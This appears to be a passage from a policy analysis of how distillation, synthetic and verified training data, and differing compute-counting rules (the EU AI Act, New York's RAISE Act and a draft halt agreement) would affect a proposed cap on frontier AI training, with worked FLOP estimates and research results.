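*Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), which introduced a small coding model trained partly on text from GPT-3.5, called it plausible for a student to beat its teacher on a narrow task. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gave a broader result. It reported that phi-4, a later model in the same series with 14 billion parameters, beat its teacher, GPT-4o, on two tests of science and mathematics.

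Synthetic text made up most of phi-4's training data. Microsoft's researchers generated about 400 billion tokens of 50 kinds, starting from carefully chosen web pages, books and code. They ran generated programs against tests. For questions without a reliable answer, they had a model answer several times and used the most common answer. They dropped questions as too easy if every answer agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if the answers were completely inconsistent.

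Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) reported a clearer case in formal mathematics, where a program called Lean checks every step of a proof. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, they trained two general models from Alibaba, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, on proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a specialised model with 671 billion. The two models then generated their own proofs and trained on the ones that Lean accepted.

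When a student failed to prove a theorem, a Lean tool extracted the unfinished parts of its attempt as new, easier problems. Another language model wrote simpler versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones. In the last stage, the students practised only on problems they solved sometimes, but no more than 75 per cent of the time.

| Test | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science | GPT-4o: 50.6% | phi-4: 56.1% |
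| MATH, competition problems | GPT-4o: 74.6% | phi-4: 80.4% |
| HumanEval, programming | GPT-4o: 90.6% | phi-4: 82.6% |
| SimpleQA, factual questions | GPT-4o: 39.4% | phi-4: 3.0% |
| MiniF2F, school competition proofs in Lean, 32 attempts | DeepSeek-Prover-V2: 82.4% | Goedel-Prover-V2: 84.6% (8 billion), 88.1% (32 billion) |
| PutnamBench, university competition proofs in Lean, 32 attempts | DeepSeek-Prover-V2: 22 of 644 | Goedel-Prover-V2: 43 of 644 (32 billion) |

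Such gains can be uneven. Phi-4 scored higher than its teacher on reasoning but much lower on recalling facts, because a small model has limited room to store facts and checking the training data doesn't change that. To guard against leaked test questions, Abdin and colleagues also tested phi-4 on mathematics contests held after they had collected the training data, and it outscored much larger models on those too. But the report doesn't isolate the cause, since phi-4 also learned from human-written questions, which the researchers found substantially more effective than synthetic ones.

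A student can beat its teacher without beating the best existing models. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, was already available when phi-4 came out, so phi-4 surpassed its teacher but did not clearly surpass the frontier. By the usual rule of thumb, its pre-training on about 10 trillion tokens took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under the November draft's Strict Threshold. A developer held to that threshold could try the same approach with a frontier model as the teacher.

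In the Lean experiment, the students outperformed the largest prover that had taught them and were the strongest openly released provers at the time. Lin and colleagues understate the students' dependence on a very large teacher when they write that their results show progress is possible without extremely large models. Generating examples of corrected proofs with that teacher took 144 H100 chips. The students also benefited from Alibaba's earlier training, so the experiment combined several teachers with a verifier.

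Later provers use similar methods. *FormalML* (2025) had two existing provers attempt 88,174 problems eight times each, then trained them on the correct proofs. A single round substantially raised their first-attempt success rate without a stronger teacher. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 4 billion and 32 billion parameters partly on altered versions of verified problems, and also concluded that strong proving does not require frontier-scale models.

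### How developers use one model to train the next

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). In its July 2026 *Public Summary of Training Content* for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic disclosed that some of the model's synthetic data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market. It also said that training may include data from employees' use of internal versions.

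The system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model released in June, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among Anthropic's training sources. Anthropic also says there that Mythos 5 was the most capable model it had ever trained, so any Anthropic models that generated data for Mythos 5 were less capable than it. That doesn't prove the synthetic data caused the improvement, because Mythos 5 also learned from a great deal of other data.

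Less is publicly known about OpenAI. The newsletter Forward Future summarised an interview in which OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, described a turn towards model-generated data, especially for coding. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model is not a modification of an earlier one. This means its training didn't start from an older model's weights, though it could still have been trained on an older model's answers.

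These disclosures show that the practice is normal at Anthropic and probably at OpenAI, but not how much synthetic data the companies used, how they checked it, or how much capability it added.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Developers often use verifiers in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own checked answers, as in expert iteration. Several researchers doubt that this training gives the model abilities it didn't already have.

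Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. The pattern was the same in programming, where the verifier ran tests and lucky guesses were almost impossible. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, and can make it lose some of them. Distillation from a stronger teacher did add new ways of reasoning.

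*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why this might happen. If all of the model's attempts at a problem are wrong, the verifier rewards none of them, so the model learns nothing from problems that are slightly too hard for it to solve.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how little the training changes. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters, raising the share of 120 hard competition problems it solved on a single attempt from 10 to 19.3 per cent. They then let the original model write the solutions, but replaced its next token with the trained model's wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4 per cent of tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Just forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35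 per cent. The original model could evidently write most of a successful solution already. But making it favour its own most likely answers brought no consistent gain on these problems, so the training had changed some important choices as well as making the model more consistent.

Other researchers argue that more reliable steps can add up to a new ability. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give the example of a five-step problem. A model that gets each step right 30 per cent of the time solves the whole problem 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3^5), and has a 73 per cent chance of failing 128 times in a row. If training raises each step to 70 per cent, the model solves the problem 16.8 per cent of the time.

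In one experiment, models trained only on single operations in four invented algebra systems were tested on problems with two to five operations. They solved some problems they could not solve before, and their success rate on whole problems closely tracked the product of their success rates on the steps. Some individual skills got worse because the training rewarded average performance.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. The researchers pre-trained a model with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. Reinforcement learning never improved its pass@128 on problems of that length, which it could already solve. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which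 it could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on longer problems too, by up to 42 per cent. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which it almost never solved, did not produce those gains.

This fits the Lean results. Lin and colleagues kept adjusting the difficulty of their problems, and their students stayed ahead of the teacher even when each model had 8,192 attempts at each of MiniF2F's 244 test problems. The teacher solved 88.9 per cent, the smaller student 90.2 per cent (about three more problems) and the larger student 92.2 per cent (about eight more). These differences are small, but they are hard to explain if the students had only become more reliable at what the teacher could already do.

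Whether this training raises capability under a frontier rule partly depends on how regulators measure it. Much of the training adds nothing if a model needs to succeed only once in 256 attempts, but it can nearly double a score if the model has to succeed on the first. The single-attempt measure seems better for most dangerous uses, since an attacker or an automated researcher often can't tell which of 256 answers is right. Where they can, for example with a proof checker, the training mainly saves them the extra attempts.

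### Subjects that are hard to check

Most subjects have no automatic checker like Lean. Developers can ask another model to judge the answers, but a more capable judge doesn't always choose better data. Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write news summaries, then trained new models on selected summaries. The models trained on selections by the stronger Llama 3 performed worse than those trained on Llama 2's own selections.

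Even a verifier that checks final answers perfectly may let through bad reasoning, since a model can reach the right answer through faulty steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding correct answers does not ensure that the written reasoning supports or affects the answer. Zhang, Neubig and Yue got better results when they also checked the intermediate steps, but they could check these steps only because they had constructed every problem themselves.

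Formal mathematics has a similar gap. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means what the original problem meant. Lin and colleagues had people inspect a sample of the problems that provers had failed to solve in an earlier dataset, and over 80 per cent were bad translations. They trained a better translator and used language models to judge its translations, but it still failed on 72 of 300 problems.

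Verified data is therefore likely to improve models faster at mathematics and programming than at subjects such as strategy or persuasion, where nobody can check an answer quickly. Ignoring verified data in a halt would still be risky, because programming is central to AI research and a developer can test many research ideas by running code and measuring the result.

### What a frontier rule would have to cover

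Under a frontier rule, regulators could allow plain imitation, including very large synthetic datasets that copy a public model's answers without selecting among them. They could usually allow verified data too if both the teacher and the student were far below the best existing models, because the student would only be catching up. They would have to restrict work in which a model near the frontier generates answers to problems it usually fails, something outside the model selects the good answers, and a general-purpose model trains on them.

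The restriction would have to cover any selection of training data meant to make a student model better than its teacher, not just selection by proof checkers and tests, because voting, search and model judges can also make the data better than the teacher's average output. It would also have to cover research on generating problems of the right difficulty, since the gains seem to depend on that. Research on verifiers for subjects that now lack them may matter even more, because one good verifier could support many rounds of training. The proof checker Lean and ordinary software tests should stay unrestricted, because mathematicians and programmers need them for work unrelated to training AI.

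Specialised models are harder to classify. A small theorem prover can be the best in the world at Lean proofs and useless at nearly everything else. If regulators defined the frontier separately for each subject, they would restrict that prover, even though the November draft encourages scientific discovery and a prover alone is far from superintelligence. It would make more sense to restrict only the use of its proofs to train general-purpose models.

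A limit on training compute would cover little of this work. Suppose a model with 32 billion parameters makes 20 attempts at each of a million problems, writing 10,000 tokens each time. At two operations per parameter for each token, the attempts take about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If the model solves 88 per cent of the problems at least once, and the developer trains a model of the same size on one correct answer to each of those, the training takes about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, well under the Monitored Threshold. The attempts would probably count towards the limit only in reinforcement learning, where they are arguably part of the training run.

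## What distillation could achieve while frontier training is halted

Plain distillation rarely takes a student past its teacher, but a student that comes close could still matter during a halt. Developers could no longer train models as large as the biggest existing ones, but they could still train smaller models on the outputs of those large models. How much of the larger models' capability they could recover depends on how students learn, how strong a teacher they can access, and whose computation the rules count.

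### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. If a developer can see the teacher's scores, the student can train to match the probabilities by minimising the loss

L = −τ² × Σ_a σ_a(z_T / τ) × log σ_a(z_S / τ)

where z_T and z_S are the teacher's and the student's scores, σ_a(z) = e^(z_a) / Σ_b e^(z_b) is the probability of token a, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

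The number τ is called the temperature. Suppose the teacher gives three candidate tokens scores of 4, 2 and 0. At τ = 1 their probabilities are 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. At τ = 2 they are 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent, so the student learns more about which of the less likely tokens are nearly right. The factor τ² keeps this flattening from weakening the training signal. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got their best students at τ = 1, with no flattening.

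If the owner of a closed model doesn't reveal its probabilities, the student has to learn from the teacher's written answers. These can be much more useful if they include the reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on reasoning written by small or mid-sized commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, its score rose from under 1 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3.4 per cent. On MATH, a harder test, the reasoning added little, with scores of 12 to 16 per cent against 11 per cent for final answers alone. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than the full version, so hiding a model's full reasoning makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it.

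A further problem is that a student trained only on the teacher's text must, in use, continue its own text, including mistakes it never saw in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual remedy, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes answers and the teacher scores them token by token. This normally requires the teacher's probabilities, but *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't. The teacher writes a solution, and a copy of the student that can see this solution scores the attempts the student made without it. The method also works with closed teacher models because it needs only their text.

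### Reasoning is cheap to copy

DistilBERT, the small student model described earlier, dates from when language models mostly classified text and answered short questions. Newer results suggest that student models can also learn to produce long chains of reasoning with little compute.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) includes figures from Alibaba's report on its Qwen3 models. A model trained with on-policy distillation scored 74.4 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, after 1,800 hours of chip time. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours. If the chips were comparable to H100s, the 16-chip cluster that the November draft leaves unmonitored could provide those 1,800 hours in under five days.

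In another of the study's experiments, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters was trained on a teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts, then reached 70 per cent on the same competition after only about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. In a related comparison, a student matched its teacher with 50 to 100 times less compute than reinforcement learning needed. This is probably because the teacher scores every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one score for a whole answer.

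These savings apply only to copying an existing model. Someone had to train DistilBERT's teacher first, and training both models took more compute than training the teacher alone. A ban on large training runs would still let anyone with a suitable teacher distill it, because distillation takes less compute.

### When an existing teacher makes distillation worthwhile

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, measured when distillation is better than ordinary training. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text, and found that the student's loss follows a formula of this form:

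L_S = L_T + g × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's parameter count, and D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on. A, B and the exponents are constants fitted to the results. The factor g grows as the teacher gets stronger relative to the student, because a strong teacher is harder to imitate. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises g, and past a certain point improving the teacher makes the student worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. The formula predicted losses to within about 1 per cent.

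Whether distillation is worthwhile depends on who pays for the teacher. In simplified form, the total compute is

6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

for training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher, where N_T is the teacher's parameters and D_T the tokens it trained on. Take a student with 8 billion parameters that learns from 1 trillion tokens, and an invented teacher with 70 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion. The three terms come to 4.8 × 10^22, 1.4 × 10^23 and 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

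A developer who wants only a student model and has no teacher would get a better student by using all the compute to train it directly than by dividing the compute between training a teacher, running it, and training the student on its outputs. Busbridge and colleagues found this at every compute budget they considered. But if the teacher already exists, or will also serve other purposes, distillation gives a better student up to a certain amount of compute, beyond which ordinary training catches up. That amount is greater for larger students.

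A halt would strengthen the case for distillation, because the third term would be an amount of compute that nobody could legally use again. In the example, that term is more than six times the Strict Threshold. Developers could still benefit from earlier large training runs by distilling the old models.

Ordinary training might still do as well as distillation when a small model trains for long enough. A model with 8 billion parameters can train on about 21 trillion tokens before it reaches the cap of 10^24 FLOP. A model with 30 billion parameters can train on only 5.5 trillion, so distillation is more likely to help. The formula describes how well models predict ordinary web text, so it probably understates what a student can gain from a teacher's reasoning, which most web pages don't contain.

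The capacity gap has a parallel in reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites experiments in which small students learned more from a weaker model's short reasoning than from a frontier model's long, elaborate reasoning. For a small student, the best model in the world may therefore be no better a teacher than a decent open one. If so, cutting off access to the strongest closed models would do little to slow the people with the fewest chips.

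### What happens to running costs without new teachers

Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms cut the cost of running open models of a given quality about 3-fold a year. Steven Byrnes proposes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this decline may be largely due to distillation. As the largest models improve, developers distil them into better small models, which then match the quality that used to require a larger model.

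The numbers are at least plausible. A student with 8 billion parameters needs roughly a ninth of the computation of a teacher with 70 billion. If the student were good enough for a given task, a single distillation would reduce computation by as much as two years of 3-fold annual declines. But Byrnes proposes this without measuring it. Small models also improved through better web text and longer training, and nobody has separated those effects from the effect of distillation.

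If Byrnes is right, a halt would slow the fall in running costs after a while. At first, developers would distil the strongest existing models into smaller and smaller students. After that, with no stronger teachers, further savings would have to come from better distillation or other improvements in method. The rates of catch-up that Scher measured, such as the 16-fold yearly fall in training compute at the median threshold, come from a period when new teachers kept appearing, so they are probably too high for the later years of a halt.

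### An 8-billion-parameter student under the draft agreement

Suppose somebody has an open model with 8 billion parameters from before the halt and a stronger model to learn from. The stronger model writes 400,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. Fine-tuning the smaller model on them takes

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP

This training run would use about a fiftieth of the compute set by the Monitored Threshold, so nobody would have to report it. Based on Scher and colleagues' estimate of how fast 16 H100s can train a model, the run would take under four hours on that hardware.

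Training a new model of the same size on 1 trillion tokens from the teacher takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. That is almost five times the Monitored Threshold, so the developer would need approval and could use only whitelisted methods. An unmonitored cluster could still finish the run in about five weeks, so the rule would depend on people obeying it or on someone reporting violations.

A developer could train an 8-billion-parameter model on up to 208 billion tokens without approval. If the model was older than the agreement, the developer could get approval to train it on up to 2.1 trillion tokens before reaching the Post-training Threshold.

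None of these figures includes the teacher's computation, because the draft's definition of a training run appears to exclude answers the teacher generates in advance. Article II lists data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, but this doesn't add to the FLOP count. On-policy distillation is less clear, because the teacher scores the student's answers while the student trains. An inspector could reasonably count that scoring as part of the run.

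### Counting the teacher under European and New York law

The European Commission has already had to decide how much of a teacher's computation to count. Its non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use two counts. The first is for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, with 10^23 FLOP as the main indicator, and includes only computation that directly updates the model's parameters. The second is for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, and includes nearly all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

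The second count includes the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even data that the developer discards. If a teacher generates 100 answers and the developer keeps the best ten, all 100 count. The count excludes the computation used to train the teacher and to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. A developer near the limit could therefore lower its total by publishing the teacher's answers, an odd incentive in a regime meant to limit capabilities.

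The amount of computation counted also depends on the student's starting weights. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) made a student by removing half the parameters of a 32-billion-parameter model and then distilling the original into what remained. Because this kind of student starts with some of its teacher's weights, the European guidelines would add the computation used to train them. They would not add it for an equally capable student that started from random weights. When a company distils its own general-purpose model, however, the Commission regards the student as a later stage of the same model, so the company's obligations continue.

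New York, by contrast, dropped a clause on distillation from its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. As first signed in December 2025, the act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them, as A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an amendment removed both the distillation clause and the cost threshold. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

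The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. It doesn't mention synthetic data or a teacher model's computation. A company could distil a model trained with 10^26 FLOP into a much smaller one, and the smaller one would fall outside the definition unless its own training passed the limit.

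The table applies these rules to the new 8-billion-parameter model. It assumes the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter teacher generated all 1 trillion tokens and the developer kept them private. The last row shows Anthony Aguirre's proposal to add the teacher's training.

| Rule | What counts | Total (FLOP) | Limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November draft | Training the student | 4.8 × 10^22 | Approval above 10^22, ban above 10^24 |
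| EU, general-purpose model | Training the student | 4.8 × 10^22 | 10^23 |
| EU, systemic risk | Training the student and generating its data | 1.9 × 10^23 | 10^25 |
| New York | Training the student and any later changes | 4.8 × 10^22 | 10^26 |
| Aguirre's proposal | Training the student and the teacher | At least 6.3 × 10^24 | 10^27 |

Only the draft agreement would impose requirements based on the student's compute. But even if its drafters adopted the European method of counting compute for systemic risk, the fine-tuning run would still fall below the Monitored Threshold. The teacher would use 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP to write the 4 billion tokens. If it wrote ten times as many and the developer kept a tenth of them, the total would be about 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP, still under the threshold. But adding the teacher's training compute would put both students over the Strict Threshold.

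### Who could catch up

The first gains could come from people with a few chips, who could fine-tune an open model on a stronger model's reasoning within days. The student could improve greatly in mathematics, programming and other subjects where it already has the necessary knowledge. It would improve much less in factual recall, where phi-4 fell far behind its teacher, but this weakness would matter less if the student could search the internet.

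Companies with approval for larger runs could go further. At the Strict Threshold, they could train a 30-billion-parameter model on a mixture of human text and a teacher's answers. Training DeepSeek-V3 took only three times that much compute, and methods have improved since. Such a student might match the best older models on many tests within months, though probably not on long or unfamiliar tasks.

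Countries outside the agreement would not be bound by its thresholds, but they would have trouble buying chips. Scher and colleagues also mention the option of barring them from renting chips or using AI models through online services in member countries. That would cut off their access to closed models as teachers, but not to open models, which anyone can copy.

How far these groups could get by imitation depends on the best teacher model they can use. A company that kept its strongest model for internal use would stay ahead of outsiders, who could learn only from what it had released. Distillation would make other groups' models more capable, while the leading companies would benefit mostly through lower costs, since they could distil their strongest models into smaller ones for their own products.

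### Extraction from American models

Chinese developers have already shown how laboratories with fewer chips might use other companies' models. The November report by two Republicans, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, said federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American frontier models.

The fraudulent accounts mentioned earlier had 40 times as many exchanges with Claude as there were prompts in the first stage of the Qwen3 experiment. Those exchanges contained an estimated 32 billion tokens, eight times as many as the fine-tuning run above. Extraction on this scale could supply much of a model's training in reasoning or in using software tools. But 32 billion tokens is only about 0.6 per cent of the text in a run at the Strict Threshold, so the developer would still have to build a capable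 general model first, with its own chips and data. This fits Fedasiuk's view that Chinese laboratories also do serious research of their own.

The House report gives a recent example of how small the gap can be. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had judged it too dangerous for general release. The House chairmen concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

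They attribute much of China's apparent progress to extraction, but this example only partly supports that claim. Mythos Preview was never generally released, so Zhipu could not easily have collected millions of its answers. Zhipu could have learned from weaker American models, or from stronger ones released later, and then used reinforcement learning to go further. It could also have reached that level mostly through its own work.

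An American laboratory could test how much of Chinese models' progress comes from extraction. It could take an open Chinese model that had finished its first large training run, train one copy on 32 billion tokens of answers from the laboratory's own model and another on the same amount of text from open sources, and compare both with the model the Chinese company released. If the first copy came much closer to the released model's performance, extraction would look important. If both copies did about equally well, published methods and data would explain most of the progress.

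Zhipu's release matters for a halt regardless of how the company built the model. The weights are public, so anybody can use the model as a teacher without opening an account or deceiving its owner. The House report puts the cost of removing its safeguards at a few thousand dollars of compute.

### Would a smaller gap steady a halt?

The country that is behind has a reason to reject a freeze, because it would lock in the other country's lead. Allowing distillation could make the agreement easier to accept, because the follower could legally narrow the gap while the cap kept it from training anything much stronger. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A shared cap that allowed distillation would let China catch up without either country racing ahead.

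The leader might see this differently. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. An American government that valued this lead would see it shrink each month, and might be tempted to leave the agreement before the lead was gone. The temptation would be weaker if the government cared mostly about its lead in chips, because distillation doesn't reduce a hardware advantage.

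A smaller gap would also shorten the warning if somebody broke the agreement. A follower six months behind has to catch up before it can build anything more dangerous than existing models, which gives others time to respond. After a successful distillation, it could skip most of that catching up. But it would probably still need a very large training run to go well beyond its teacher, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding the chips for that run. The lost warning time would matter most if a new method made the large run unnecessary.

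A narrower gap between the United States and China seems more likely to steady a halt than to break it, as long as both accept the cap and inspectors can find large runs. The spread of distilled models to small groups is harder to defend. Busbridge and colleagues warn that small, capable models reduce the resources that malicious users need, for example to produce targeted misinformation. A group with 16 chips is unlikely to threaten the balance between governments, but it could use a distilled model for cyberattacks, and there could be thousands of such groups.

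The danger from distillation during a halt would depend largely on how capable the available models were when it began, since a cap on training would not make them less capable. A government that expects to need a halt therefore has a reason to restrict the release of its strongest models' weights beforehand, because afterwards it could limit only the student models distilled from them.

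## Whether compute caps push researchers toward data and synthetic data

When governments ration one input, producers usually turn to unrestricted ones. A developer who can no longer train larger models would have to improve them in other ways, such as choosing better text or generating new text with existing models, which would probably not count as training under the November draft. By this argument, a cap would speed up data work, which would offset part of the cap's effect.

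The opposite argument is that a compute cap would slow data work along with the rest of AI research. Researchers judge data mostly by training models on it, so a cap that makes training scarce also limits data experiments.

### Can researchers replace compute?

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose research output Y depends equally on compute K and labour L, each set to 1 today:

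Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If compute falls to a tenth and σ is 2, about 2.8 times as much labour restores the old output. If σ is 0.5, no amount of labour can raise output above a fifth of its old level.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, for frontier AI research and got opposite results from two models. Compute and labour were strong substitutes in the baseline model, but σ was close to zero in the model that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. Both estimates are uncertain because good data on research compute and wages were hard to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls the evidence mixed, and says it is unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

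That question matters less under a cap, because the largest legal run would stop growing. A 10^22 FLOP experiment uses a ten-thousandth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run but a hundredth of the compute of a run at the Strict Threshold, so researchers could test ideas much closer to the scale at which they would use them.

The draft also limits the size of each run but not the number of runs. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach the Monitored Threshold, so a company with 100,000 of them could do about 6,000 runs a week just below it, unless the research rules prohibited this. Chips previously used to train the company's largest models would be free for experiments and for generating text. This kind of cap could therefore give the biggest developers more compute for experiments, which weakens the argument that caps make it scarcer. A limit on a developer's total compute would not have the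 same effect.

### Four data innovations out of 36

Barnett used the 2025 catalogue of 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to study limits on total compute. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, then counted how many innovations would have been possible under a given limit. Limiting researchers to the equivalent of 8 H100s would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting their total operations to roughly 10^21 FLOP, the amount used to train GPT-2. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

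Only four of the 36 innovations, or 11 per cent, are in the category for data and tokenization.

| Innovation | Year | Compute used (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 |
| SentencePiece | 2018 | Negligible |
| Line-level deduplication | 2019 | 2.8 × 10^21 |
| Annealing on high-quality data | 2024 | 1.25 × 10^23 |

Byte-pair encoding and SentencePiece split text into tokens. Only deduplication and annealing (finishing a training run on better text) concern what the text contains. Both took more than 10^21 FLOP, but this is weak evidence that data research needs more compute than most research. There are only two cases, the deduplication work ran on hardware equivalent to about two H100s, and the annealing figure covers all the experiments in Li and colleagues' DataComp-LM project.

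Data may have mattered more than its small share suggests. In their experiment, Patel and Han found larger gains from data than from model recipes. Barnett counted methods that the two developers cited, and developers probably say more about their architectures than about their data. The catalogue also leaves out post-training, failed experiments and closed models.

It also cannot test the substitution argument directly, because it covers years when leading laboratories had plenty of compute. Barnett expects that under scarcity researchers would run smaller experiments, abandon unpromising ones sooner, and perhaps turn to innovations that take less compute to develop. However, the compute used to develop new innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP, and a tight limit would rule out more innovations. Some of that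 growth probably reflects how much compute researchers had rather than how much they needed.

### What a data experiment costs

In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), from the Chinese company ModelBest and two Chinese universities, tried to reduce the compute needed to test data. The usual test, training a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, takes about 1,200 H100-hours. They instead took a model that had nearly finished training, trained it on 10 billion more tokens, 30 per cent of them from the data under test, and measured how much its scores improved. This took about 110 H100-hours. Training the starting model on about a trillion tokens takes roughly 6 × 10^21 FLOP, but this is below the Monitored Threshold, and researchers can reuse the model for many tests.

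The fastText filter needs almost no AI chips. Scoring 15 trillion tokens with it takes 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors, so a limit on AI chips would not affect that step.

Synthetic data research divides its compute differently. For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues had models rewrite web pages as tables, mathematics problems, tutorials, and questions and answers. For each test, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, usually half rewritten and half original. Each training run used about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, or 1.5 per cent of the Monitored Threshold.

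Generating the text for one test took between 8 days and more than 15 months of one chip's time, depending on the generator. Training on that text would take about ten days at the speed of Wang and colleagues' runs. The slowest generator therefore used more than 40 times as much chip time as the training would, and a training cap would not cover any of the time spent generating text.

For most instructions, models with about 1 billion parameters wrote training text as useful as that from models with 12 or 27 billion. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality training set with rewritten low-quality pages, the average test score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. A developer running short of good web text could therefore use a very small model to rewrite low-quality pages into useful training text.

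Systematic comparisons use far more compute. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models to compare natural and synthetic text. The table converts these compute budgets into time on an unmonitored 16-chip cluster, treating every chip as an H100.

| Work | GPU-hours | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' quick test | 110 | 7 hours |
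| The same test from scratch | 1,200 | 3 days |
| Niklaus and colleagues' final dataset, 486 billion tokens | 14,700 | 38 days |
| Kang and colleagues' whole study | Over 100,000 | Over 8 months |

Small experiments can also give misleading results. Wang and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu beat FineWeb on HellaSwag after 8 billion tokens of training, but FineWeb was ahead on that test and two others after 380 billion. Scher notes that, according to practitioners, many ideas that work in small experiments scale poorly. So the opposite argument is somewhat convincing for a group with 16 chips, which could test many filters but would struggle to find out which ones still help in a large run. It is much less convincing for a company with thousands of chips and permission to train up to the cap.

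### Chinese developers under chip controls

American export controls have made advanced chips scarce for Chinese developers for several years, so their work gives some evidence of how researchers respond when compute is short. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1-405B, which performed no better. Training took 2.8 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, and 30.8 million GPU-hours for Llama on H100s. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, since Llama 3.1-405B is one of the two models that Shah described as using compute to compensate for inefficient methods.

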